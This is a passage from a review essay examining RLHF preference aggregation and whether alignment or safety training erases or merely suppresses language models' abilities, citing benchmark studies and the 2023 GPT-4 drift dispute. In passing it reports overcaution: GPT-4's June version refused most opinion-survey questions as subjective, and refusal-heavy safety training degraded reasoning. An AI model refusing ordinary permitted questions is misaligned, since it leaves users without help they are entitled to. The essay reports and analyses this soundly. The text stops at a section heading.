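Xiao and colleagues asked why RLHF works so well when it breaks so many axioms. Their explanation is that usually at most one person labels each pair, so each comparison has a clear winner in the data rather than, say, a 60 to 40 split. They proved that the fitted reward then satisfies pairwise majority consistency. It also gives the top score to any answer that beats every rival. When several people do label a pair, developers can get the same guarantee by replacing their labels with the majority's choice.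 The reward then ranks answers by the number of rivals they beat, which is known as the Copeland rule. In the grandmother example, A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so the reward would favour A.

The result is correct, but it is a weaker defence than it looks, because it applies to the labels collected rather than to the population. Suppose a separate randomly chosen person judges each of the three pairs about the grandmother. A wins both of its comparisons 36 percent of the time, and B wins both of its comparisons 40 percent of the time. In the remaining 24 percent, the labels form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The reward would follow the labels and still rank B first more often than A. However, a real reward model learns from many similar questions. Labels from different people on those questions probably act much like repeated votes on one question,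 in which case the reward would again follow the Borda count.

Majority labels remove the minority's view before training begins. Xiao and colleagues found that RLHF also does not meet a condition they call group preference matching, which concerns fairness between subgroups with different preferences.

### How often more than one answer will do

The theorems don't show how common real disagreement is. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), Chua, Lee and colleagues looked for it in Malaysia, where people differ in language, religion and region. Even the date of independence can defensibly be given as 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

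Chua and colleagues based their prompts on topics from Malaysian online discussions and had three language models answer each one. Three judges from a pool of 20 participants assessed the answers to each prompt. They marked each answer as acceptable or not, rather than picking a favourite, and gave a short reason. On 85 of 107 prompts (79 percent), two or more answers were each acceptable to at least two of the three judges. Chua and colleagues call the runners-up a "hidden consensus" that a single-winner rule would discard. Under that rule, answers in the first position won 57 prompts and those in the third position won 14. But first-position answers had majority support on 79 prompts, and third-position answers had it on 73.

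Participants accepted 65 percent of all the answers they saw. If each of them had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would have passed the same test. The observed 79 percent therefore shows mainly that participants accepted answers fairly readily, and it is not evidence that cultural differences influenced their judgements. Their written reasons are better evidence for that, and some of them defend a rejected runner-up on local or practical grounds.

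Chua and colleagues also did not train a reward model. Their single-winner rule discards the runners-up, whereas a reward model scores them. The trained policy then keeps producing runners-up that score close to the winner, unless the KL penalty is weak, in which case the criticism is more apt.

### Training that does not pool in this way

Researchers have proposed many ways to handle disagreement better, and nearly all of them still change the model's parameters.

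Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that hidden context matters. On the Anthropic data that mixes helpfulness with harmlessness, the method detected the conflict between the two without any information about which raters had followed which instructions. Developers can use the ranges to favour answers that score well even at the low end. Doing this made the reward model much less likely to prefer "jailbroken" answers, in which a chatbot has been tricked into complying with a harmful request.

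MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) models groups with different preferences separately and trains the policy for the group that fares worst. If it had to choose a single answer about the grandmother, it would presumably choose B, which nobody ranks last, so a fairer procedure need not produce a different answer. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) treat MaxMin-RLHF as a special case of a broader approach. They estimate each person's preferences separately, then look for the model that gives the highest total welfare without harming any person or group beyond a chosen limit. The mathematics requires everyone's utility to be a weighted sum of the same features.

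Some researchers keep the single reward and change the loss. Halpern and colleagues describe a weighted Bradley–Terry loss, proposed by Procaccia and colleagues, that gives an answer less weight if it has many near-duplicates, so four versions of A no longer have four times the influence. Aouad and colleagues replace the usual loss with one that counts only whether the reward model ranks each pair the way the labeller did. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, this loss recovers the ranking by average utility. In a simulation with artificial personas based on real users, it reduced disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12 percent to 8 percent.

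Another option is to tailor responses to each user rather than look for one answer that suits everyone. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, surveys ways to do this. A developer can train a small set of extra parameters for each user, split the reward into a shared part and a personal part, or describe the user's preferences in the prompt, which changes no parameters. Gârbacea accepts that personalisation can trap people in filter bubbles or make them easier to manipulate, and proposes common safety limits that no user can switch off.

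Better data would help several of these methods. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per person cannot reveal which types of people a population contains, but two can under certain conditions. Some of the alternatives are still research proposals. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists personalisation, MaxMin-RLHF and Nash learning among the more explicit ways of combining preferences, but notes that part of this work is not settled practice.

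Developers can change a model's parameters without pooling everyone's preferences into one reward. An evaluator outside the model could also apply the same pooled reward to finished answers, imposing the same compromise on everyone without changing the parameters. Chang's objection to "averaged constraints" therefore gives no particular reason to move ethical judgement out of the model.

### A poor compromise and a lost ability

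It gives even less reason to think the model has lost an ability. A model that recommends B may still know the case for A and be able to write it on request. Where people agree, as they mostly would about a correct French translation, pooling makes little difference.

The failure of Pareto optimality is a possible exception. If a reward ranks an answer below one that everybody considers worse, it could train a model to translate badly because labellers disagreed about something other than translation. Pooling would then reduce the model's ability, but so far this exists only in constructed examples. Labellers can also share a mistake and reward it, but that reward would be wrong even without any disagreement to pool.

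To show that pooling itself damages a model's abilities, someone would have to train the same model once on a pooled reward and once on separate ones, then compare the results on tasks such as reading and arithmetic. Ge, Gölz and their colleagues compared rewards and policies with what people want, which does not test for a loss of ability.

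## What counts as a lost ability

Suppose a model scores 80 out of 100 on an arithmetic test before RLHF and 50 afterwards. It may have lost some of its skill at arithmetic. Or it may still work out the right answers but put them in friendly sentences, which the grading program marks wrong because it accepts only a bare number. It may also decline some of the problems, perhaps because they mention poison. Each of these could produce the same score, but only a loss of skill would fit Chang's account, in which RLHF makes the model lose some of its knowledge.

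A model's competence is what it can do when given a suitable prompt, and its default behaviour is what it does when a user asks ordinarily. The model has forgotten a competence if prompting can't bring it back after later training, whereas training has suppressed a competence that remains but no longer shows by default. Refusing a task the model could do is a form of suppression, often one the developer intended. Researchers can't try every prompt, so a claim of forgetting always depends on which ones they tried.

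### How "alignment tax" changed its meaning

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) described a concern that alignment might impose a "tax" on performance, leaving aligned models weaker than unaligned ones. They tested this at Anthropic without RLHF, by comparing models' scores with and without a prompt inserted before each task. The prompt was about 4,600 words long and contained 14 invented conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. On two tests of writing Python code, small models did clearly worse with the prompt, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. The small models' lower scores can't have been caused by forgetting, because a prompt changes no parameters and removing it restores the original scores.

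Ouyang and colleagues gave an economic reason to care about the alignment tax. If an alignment technique reduces performance too much, developers might not adopt it, and customers would have a reason to prefer unaligned models. In this sense, the tax includes both lost performance and the extra resources that alignment requires, such as computation. For the largest InstructGPT model, the final SFT and RLHF runs took less than 2 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3.

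*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) keeps some of this broader sense by counting how hard a technique is to implement as well as the abilities lost. Elsewhere, "alignment tax" has mostly narrowed to mean a drop in test scores. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, though researchers ought to measure whether the loss occurs rather than assume it in the definition. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) is more careful and treats the loss as dependent on how people train and test the model. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, reserves "alignment tax" for suppressed abilities and uses "catastrophic forgetting" for destroyed ones. That would be a useful convention, but most papers don't follow it, so a reported tax may refer to either kind of loss.

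### One formula, several taxes

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as a difference between two scores:

Δ_tax = Φ(θ_before) − Φ(θ_after)

Φ is the score on a chosen set of tests, and θ stands for the model's parameters before and after alignment. A positive result means that the model got worse. In the definition, "before" is a model fresh from pre-training, but Sun and colleagues' experiments start from the "Instruct" versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which their developers had already trained to follow instructions. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same two models as its reference. These experiments therefore measure the loss of ability from one more round of training and leave out any earlier loss.

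Whether an ability counts as lost can depend entirely on the starting point. Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on DROP, a set of questions about short passages that often require counting or comparing numbers. They ran the test once with only an instruction and once with four worked passages in the prompt. The RLHF model below is the version without the extra text-prediction training.

| Largest model (175 billion parameters) | No worked examples | Worked examples |
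|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base model) | 27.5 | 35.3 |
| After SFT | 15.8 | 35.9 |
| After RLHF | 13.1 | 27.8 |
| Tax, measured from the base model | 14.4 | 7.5 |
| Tax, measured from the SFT model | 2.7 | 8.1 |

The 8.1-point drop is probably the best of the four figures for judging RLHF, because it starts from the SFT model and because testing with worked examples comes closer to measuring competence. Someone could cite the 14.4 points to blame RLHF or the 2.7 to excuse it. SFT accounts for most of the drop without worked examples, but with them the whole loss comes from RLHF.

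### The dispute over ChatGPT

By the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 had got worse, and Chang appeals to reports of this kind. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the versions OpenAI released in March and June in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They first asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 was right 97.6 percent of the time in March and 2.4 percent in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

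Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University pointed out the flaw in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. All 500 test numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 percent. When they tried 500 composite numbers with no factor below 30, the March version called almost all of them prime, while the June version called almost all of them composite. In their view, neither version could test for primes, and only the default guess had changed. In one transcript, the March version lists the primes up to 139 as possible divisors of 19,997, then states, without doing any division, that none of them divides it.

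Chen and colleagues revised the test, adding 500 composite numbers drawn at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0 percent in March to 51.1 percent in June, and the June version called about 99 percent of the numbers composite. The March score doesn't necessarily show real skill, because a model could score about 84 percent by calling every number that ends in an even digit or a 5 composite and every other number prime. About two thirds of the composite numbers in that range end in one of those digits.

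So Narayanan and Kapoor were right that GPT-4 had little skill at this task to lose, but the revised test shows that more changed than the model's guess. Chen and colleagues had asked the model to think step by step. In March it did so, writing 638 characters on average, but in June it wrote only about four. Without that request, accuracy fell much less between March and June, from 59.6 to 51.0 percent.

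A harder task more clearly separates the skill from the habit of writing out steps. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 how many "happy" numbers lay in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because it gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6 to 35.2 percent in the June version when it was asked for steps, but rose from 27.0 to 32.0 percent when it wasn't. The June version was no worse at answering directly, but it had mostly stopped writing the steps that produced the earlier high score.

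This looks like suppression, although a prompt that brought the steps back would have been better evidence. In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) reported no evidence of lost capability, but said that eliciting it now required slightly different prompts. In their original reply, they confirmed that the June version didn't produce steps when asked, but they didn't give a prompt that restored them.

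In the same study, GPT-4's coding score fell because its answers were in a format the test rejected. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of answers that ran and passed the tests as submitted fell from 52 percent in March to 10 percent in June. The June version had put quotation marks around its code, apparently for display, and these stopped the program from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70 percent of the June answers passed, compared with 52 percent in March, so the model had improved at the task even though its original score fell. GPT-4 also answered fewer opinion-survey questions, 22.1 percent in June compared with 97.6 percent in March, because it refused more of them. In one example from June, it refused on the grounds that the question was subjective.

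Averages can also understate a change, as *HyperRepair* (2026) notes about fine-tuning in general. GPT-4's score on a medical exam fell only from 86.6 to 82.4 percent, but 12.2 percent of its answers changed, so it corrected some old mistakes while making new ones.

None of this shows that RLHF was the cause. Kathy McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University, suggested to Scientific American that safety training might have made the model write less when answering questions about primes. Kapoor suspected that the fine-tuning data contained a different mix of primes and composites. Outsiders couldn't check either idea. Narayanan and Kapoor also conceded that a frustrated user would take little comfort in hearing that an ability still exists but now needs a new prompt.

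### Tests that tell forgetting from suppression

The easiest way to test whether an ability is lost is to change the prompt. On DROP, adding worked examples cut the gap between GPT-3 and the RLHF model from 14.4 to 7.5 points, so about half of the apparent loss was suppression. On translation from French, 15 worked examples only cut the gap from 14.8 to 13.4 points, which looks more like forgetting. Rewording the prompt can work too. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Kotha and colleagues as evidence that a different prompt can restore abilities that a model seemed to have lost. A failed prompt therefore doesn't prove that an ability is gone, because another prompt might still succeed.

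Brief retraining can reveal knowledge that prompting doesn't. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on facts about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers, and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on facts about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on questions about the original people dropped from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent.

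To see whether the model still had the old facts, Zheng and colleagues retrained it briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. One invented person's birthday gives no clue to another's, so a correct answer had to come from facts the model had kept. Accuracy returned to nearly 100 percent when they retrained the model after the first 150 steps, and to 96 percent when they did so at the end of the new training, so by then it had lost only a few percent of the facts. Zheng and colleagues call the rest of the apparent loss "spurious forgetting", though a user who can only write prompts may still be unable to get at those facts.

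Safety training gave a similar result. Llama-2-7B-Chat at first resisted every harmful request in a standard test. After training on ten examples that gave it an obedient persona, it resisted none, and after training on ten examples of refusals, it again resisted about 99 percent. This is weaker evidence that the original training survived, because ten examples might be enough to teach a capable model to refuse from scratch.

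Palit and colleagues found that hidden and erased knowledge can occur in the same model. They also used invented biographies, training a model on new people whose answers resembled those of only one of the original groups. Recall of the other group collapsed, partly recovered without any of its facts reappearing in training, and then slowly declined. In a simplified model of memory, the collapse came from a shift that pushed all the old facts towards the new answers at once. Even at the lowest point, the correct answer still ranked first among the affected group's possible answers for most of its facts. The slow decline came from separate changes to individual facts, and undoing the shared shift didn't repair it. Researchers can't distinguish the two kinds of loss from a single score, and the size of the apparent loss depends on when training stops.

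Neither study used RLHF. Zheng and colleagues' recovery test would work equally well on a model before and after RLHF, as long as the retraining examples couldn't teach the model the test answers.

Researchers can also interpolate, or mix the new parameters with the old ones. Restoring the old parameters completely brings back every ability, so it proves nothing. A mixture is informative if it recovers most of the ability and keeps most of the new behaviour. Even then, the old parameters may have supplied the ability, so the result is better evidence about whether the trade-off is avoidable than about whether the new model retains the ability. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports a related experiment with an adjustable strength of alignment. Raising it from 0 to 2 lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on school mathematics from 82.2 to 65.5, but raised its score on a test of truthfulness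 from 56.4 to 61.1. Returning the strength to 0 reverses both changes.

### The argument for a negative tax

If Δ_tax is below zero, training has raised the model's score. The 2024 essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that RLHF already does this. GPT-4 is far more useful than its base model, and the leading companies all adopted RLHF, probably because they couldn't compete without it. The essay also quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper which found that alignment training improved the abilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters.

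The comparison with a base model is the weak point, because RLHF usually rewards helpfulness and harmlessness together, and helpfulness may account for the whole gain. One reader of the essay argued that the fair comparison is with a model trained only to be helpful, and doubted that leaving out harmlessness would make that model less capable. Another reader noted that alignment work could make AI more capable on average while a safe system remained harder to build than a dangerous one, and that this extra difficulty is the alignment tax that matters for adoption.

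RLHF can change how useful a model is, and so raise or lower its score, without changing its competence. For example, a base model may be able to solve a problem but not answer when a user simply asks, so its score rises if RLHF gets it to answer. To separate usefulness from competence, researchers could train one copy of a model for helpfulness alone and another for helpfulness and harmlessness, then compare both with the base model using worked examples in the prompt.

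## Measured effects on knowledge, reading and reasoning

Few studies test the same model immediately before and after RLHF. Many measure another kind of training, or compare a base model with a released model that has had several kinds of training.

### Losses in InstructGPT and a partial remedy

Ouyang and colleagues gave their models eight tests with worked examples in the prompt. The table shows the scores of the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters. For the model in the last column, they mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into RLHF.

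| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (counting and comparing in a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC (a series of questions about a passage) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| Translation from French | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 79.8 | 77.9 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
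| HellaSwag (the likeliest continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (whether a statement follows from a text) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| SST (whether a comment is positive) | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 93.8 |

From SFT to RLHF, the first five scores fell by 8 to 14 points and the last three rose by one or two. The SFT column is only an approximate baseline for RLHF, because the RLHF runs started from a separate SFT model that was also trained on some of the original text.

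In the first five tests the model writes its answer. In the last three, the testers instead check which of the given options it rates as most probable. So RLHF may have changed what the model wrote more than its ability to tell a good answer from a bad one. Part of the loss could also come from how the tests are scored, because the three tests on passages count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer, and a correct but wordier answer scores lower. Summarising is an exception to the pattern, since the model also writes its summaries but its scores did not fall.

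RLHF produced a large gain on TruthfulQA, a test of knowledge whose questions invite common misconceptions. With a few sample questions and answers in the prompt, GPT-3 gave true and informative answers 25 percent of the time, the SFT model 27 percent, and the RLHF model 75 percent. A base model imitates what people write, including their misconceptions, so some of this gain probably reflects knowledge that GPT-3 already had but did not use.

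To get the scores in the last column, Ouyang and colleagues trained on eight passages of the original training text for every answer the model wrote during RLHF, which doubled the training time. With worked examples in the prompt, this recovered the whole loss relative to GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of the losses on DROP and translation. On DROP without worked examples, it recovered only about 2 of the 14 points lost.

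A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. Ouyang and colleagues raised the coefficient to 2, a hundred times its usual value, in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover, and the model earned much less reward. The penalty applies only to the training prompts, which were mostly customers' requests, whereas the pretraining text exercises abilities that those requests seldom need.

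When Ouyang and colleagues trained the small model for twice as long, its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below, even with text mixed in.

### Large models and multiple-choice tests

Anthropic reported more encouraging results the same year in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers applied RLHF to models of up to 52 billion parameters, without first fine-tuning them on human-written answers. They averaged the scores on seven tests, which covered general knowledge, science questions and story completion. The small models scored worse after RLHF. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored better when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about the same when it contained some.

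The large models' competence stayed about the same after RLHF and became easier to use, which is still a good result. Bai and colleagues answered the question of whether alignment training compromises abilities with "an almost-categorical no".

The one exception among the seven tests was TriviaQA, on which the two largest models did not do better than their base versions. In TriviaQA, a model must recall a fact and write it down, with no options to choose from, so of the seven tests it comes closest to measuring the loss of knowledge that Chang describes.

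Bai and colleagues mention two reasons to be careful about the trend with model size. Their multiple-choice prompts listed the possible answers, which tends to help large models and hurt small ones. They also collected the human feedback on conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited large models better.

Their coding experiment is a better test of whether RLHF harms an unrelated skill. They applied ordinary RLHF, with hardly any code in the feedback, to models fine-tuned on Python. On HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions, RLHF again hurt the small models and helped the large ones. The largest model outperformed its starting version even when each had up to 100 attempts at a problem and the researchers chose the best sampling settings for both. However, the starting version did slightly better than the RLHF model once its prompt included a couple of code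 examples. Training on conversations did not make the model lose its ability to program, though it probably did not improve that ability.

OpenAI made a similar comparison in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It ran the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams on the base model and on the model after RLHF, with worked examples in both cases. The base model averaged 73.7 percent and the RLHF model averaged 74.0 percent.

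Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average. Thirteen rose and fifteen fell, ranging from a gain of 13.4 points in chemistry to a loss of 13.3 in microeconomics. Many of the exams are short, and four questions account for the whole fall in microeconomics. The longest exam, a medical self-assessment with 1,080 questions, is more informative. Its score fell from 77.9 to 74.7 percent, or by about 35 questions. But scores on three sommelier exams, with nearly a thousand questions in total, each rose by two or three points. GPT-4 lost little, if any, factual knowledge from RLHF.

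This evidence is limited because it leaves out written answers. OpenAI did not compare them because its method of collecting them probably favoured a model that follows instructions. The DROP score in the same report, 80.9, is for the base model alone, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-4's score fell after RLHF, as InstructGPT's did. Exam scores also don't measure calibration, which RLHF worsened in GPT-4.

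### Safety training for reasoning models

The largest losses come from a different kind of training, safety training of reasoning models. These models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and developers often train them further to refuse harmful requests. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the resulting loss of ability. It used SFT on 1,000 examples, with no reward model and no human comparisons, so its results are more relevant to safety training than to RLHF.

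Huang and colleagues' main model was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training an instruction-following Qwen model with 32 billion parameters to reason at length. They tried two sets of safety examples. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain includes long chains of thought before the safe answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Harmful answers |
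|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B, then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |
| s1.1-32B, then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |

AIME and MATH-500 are mathematics tests, and GPQA is a set of doctoral-level science questions. The last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully, as classified by an automatic moderator.

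DirectRefusal made the model almost perfectly safe on this measure, but left it worse at reasoning than the Qwen model it came from. SafeChain lowered scores by about 7 points on average and removed only half of the harmful answers. Two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen model gave broadly similar results on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered both models' scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered one model's score by 1 point and the other's by 8, and it did not reduce the second model's harmful answers at all.

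Huang and colleagues' experiment doesn't support their conclusion that a trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when a model is trained for one after the other. They had no comparison run on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short thoughts, so the damage may have come mostly from learning to think briefly, not from learning to refuse. GPT-4's accuracy on happy numbers had fallen in much the same way when the June 2023 version stopped writing out its steps. If shorter reasoning caused the damage, the model may still have the ability, and a prompt or a little retraining that restored long reasoning could have shown this.

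Later work is also evidence against an unavoidable trade-off. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, with another model as the judge, to train reasoning models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters for safety. They report that general reasoning did not suffer.

### Further training on released models

Most organisations that adapt a language model start from one that its developer has already trained to follow instructions. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) studied this case with seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 4 to 80 billion parameters. They trained each one on legal or medical material, using SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO.

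They then ran about 19,300 test items from 28 existing benchmarks. Some measure what a model can do with a good prompt, such as recalling facts or solving problems. Others measure its default behavior, such as answer length and when it refuses, or how reliably it follows instructions, keeps to a format and uses tools. The results are percentage changes from the model's score before the extra training, so a fall of 10 percent would take a score of 80 to 72.

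SFT did far more damage than DPO. In a comparison with the same amount of data, mix of subjects and learning rate, scores fell by up to 12.7 percent on average after SFT and by about 2.5 percent after DPO. In the main experiment, DPO produced the better result on a test of legal reasoning in five of the seven models even though it had a lower learning rate than SFT, so it did not simply teach the models less.

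DPO mostly preserved factual knowledge and skills such as mathematics. After SFT they fell by 4.3 percent in the Llama models and 11.3 percent in the Gemma models, mostly in mathematics and code. Reasoning in the Llama models fell by 1.2 percent after DPO and 8.2 percent after SFT. Reading, measured by questions about a supplied text, changed little under either method.

Of the models' abilities, multilingual performance fell most, by around 9 percent after DPO in the affected model families and by as much as 29.4 percent after SFT in the Llama models. This drop may not show up at all on an ordinary knowledge test. After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4 percent higher on a broad knowledge test but 16.4 percent lower on the multilingual tests.

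The most striking changes were in default behaviour. After SFT, the Llama and Gemma models' answers were more than a third shorter, and the Gemma models were 55 percent less likely to attempt a task with missing information, though declining such a task may be an improvement. Thede and colleagues count any harmful drift in behaviour as forgetting, a much wider definition than usual. They accept that whether such changes matter depends on the use, and point out that many models whose behaviour changed greatly kept their underlying competence.

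DPO also undid some of the damage when it followed SFT. The Llama models' ability to follow instructions fell by 13.5 percent after SFT, but was only 1.7 percent below its original level after DPO was added. This fits poorly with Chang's argument, because training on preferences restored much of the ability that the models had lost through training on example answers.

None of these runs was RLHF with a reward model and reinforcement learning. The closest was a preliminary experiment in which Thede and colleagues trained three models on legal questions using a learned reward and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. The average loss was about 4 percent, closer to DPO's than to SFT's, although the Llama model became noticeably worse at following instructions and keeping to a format. All of these figures exclude any loss from the developers'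 earlier training.

### Base models against released models

Comparing a released model with its base version would, in principle, also capture the effects of the developer's training. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* for eight pairs of models, ranging from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. They allowed 20 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right.

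On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, several base models scored far higher than their released versions when the prompt contained no worked examples. The base version of Llama 3 70B solved 90.8 percent of the problems, and the released version solved 58.2 percent. For the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, the figures were 98.9 and 67.6 percent. With eight worked examples, the gaps shrank to about 4 points for Llama and 2 for Kimi. That would suggest that the developers' training had suppressed the ability without erasing it.

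But Munjal and colleagues tested the base and released versions of each model differently, in two ways that could each produce a large gap. They made each base model start its 20 attempts with different words, which produced 20 different lines of reasoning. They sampled the released models at a temperature of 0.05, which makes a model give almost the same answer every time, so 20 attempts were little better than one. The released models also had to put their reasoning and answer into a strict data format, while a small helper model picked out the base models' answers from whatever they wrote.

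The program that marks the answers can create an apparent loss of ability. On MATH-500, the base version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points higher than the released version with one marking program, but only 0.8 points higher with another.

On MedCalc, a set of medical calculations, the base models still did better in seven of the eight pairs when the prompt included a worked example, by 19 points for Llama 3 70B and 15 for Kimi K2. This is the study's most interesting result, but it has the same problem with the 20 attempts. Some of the MedCalc figures without worked examples also look wrong. Two unrelated base models with 3 billion parameters have identical scores in six of the seven categories, which is probably a copying error.

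Other comparisons of this kind favour the released models, sometimes by a wide margin. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) tests literary and linguistic analysis. Human markers gave DeepSeek V3 40.5 percent and its base version 2.7 percent, though the prompts and answer length limits differed. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), a study of what models know about statistical distributions, the released version matched or beat the base version in every model family, though it did worse on a few individual tasks in the DeepSeek and Gemma 3 families.

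DeepSeek's training is very unlikely to have created nearly all of the model's ability to analyse a poem. *Position* (2025) points out that a reasoning test given to a base model also tests whether it follows instructions, and that base models learn to produce plausible text whether or not it is correct. A gain after training is therefore weak evidence that training supplied the ability. Similarly, the losses Munjal and colleagues report are weak evidence that training removed an ability.

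None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of RLHF. A released model has usually had SFT, some form of preference training and often reinforcement learning on checkable problems, and Munjal and colleagues say they cannot tell which of these caused the differences.

### Size, method and year

Anthropic's results suggest that RLHF harms small models but not large ones, while InstructGPT's suggest the opposite. The next table shows how many points each model gained or lost between SFT and RLHF when the prompts included worked examples and no pretraining text was mixed into RLHF training.

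| Test | 1.3 billion parameters | 6 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | +1.5 | −1.6 | −14.0 |
| DROP | −2.2 | −3.9 | −8.1 |
| QuAC | −4.1 | −2.5 | −12.8 |
| Translation from French | −3.1 | −1.8 | −8.5 |
| WSC | +1.0 | −2.9 | −12.5 |

The largest model lost the most on all five tests. One possible reason is that Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for every size, so the largest model was trained with a reward model almost thirty times smaller than itself. Bai and colleagues trained reward models of up to 52 billion parameters and found that larger ones were more robust as training went on. Neither team tested whether the reward model's size affects the loss of other abilities, so this explanation is a guess. Thede and colleagues found no consistent relation between a model's size and its losses.

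The training method seems to matter more. SFT on a narrow set of examples caused the worst losses, both in Huang and colleagues' reasoning models and in the models that Thede and colleagues adapted to law and medicine. The strength of the training matters too. Huang and colleagues used a learning rate fifty times higher than the one Thede and colleagues used for SFT, which may partly explain why 1,000 examples did so much harm. DPO caused the smallest losses of any method compared directly with SFT. The effect of RLHF proper is harder to judge, because the clearest losses come from one family of models in 2022, and its developers reversed most of them.

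The evidence on RLHF itself is also old. The two most detailed comparisons date from 2022 and GPT-4's exams from 2023, while the studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly measure something else. As of 2026, the models that lead hard tests of mathematics and coding have all had extensive training after the base stage, including preference training, which rules out a general collapse of ability. But their scores don't isolate the effect of preference training, because developers also train these models at length on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, which could more than make up for any loss in those subjects. A loss in translation or in recall of obscure facts would not show up in these scores.

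## Why fine-tuning causes forgetting, and how training can limit it

The training methods in the previous section all changed parameters that a model uses for every task, yet the losses ranged from almost nothing to two thirds of a model's score on a mathematics test. Researchers usually explain such losses by interference, in which a change that improves one task makes another worse because both depend on the same parameters.

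### When gradients conflict

Training on a task lowers its loss, which measures how badly the model does, by moving the parameters a small step against the gradient.

Suppose a model has only two parameters. The gradient of the loss is (2, 1) for translating French and (−2, 1) for writing answers that labellers prefer. Lowering the second parameter improves performance on both tasks, but lowering the first improves the translations and makes the answers worse.

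A preference step of size 0.1 changes the parameters by −0.1 × (−2, 1), which is (0.2, −0.1). To estimate the effect on a loss, multiply each parameter's change by its entry in that loss's gradient and add the results. The preference loss changes by −0.4 − 0.1 = −0.5, and the French loss by 0.4 − 0.1 = +0.3. The model has become worse at French although the preference data contained nothing about French. In general, for a small step of size η,

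change in old loss ≈ −η · (g_old · g_new)

where g_old and g_new are the two gradients and the dot multiplies them entry by entry and adds up. The old task gets worse only if this product is negative. If it is zero, the step has almost no effect on the old task, and if it is positive, the step helps. Sharing parameters therefore makes interference possible but doesn't guarantee it.

During pretraining, French text appears regularly in the data, so training corrects any decline in the model's French. Training on preferences alone lacks this correction, which is why mixing pretraining text back into InstructGPT's training helped.

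### Reinforcement learning that forgets less

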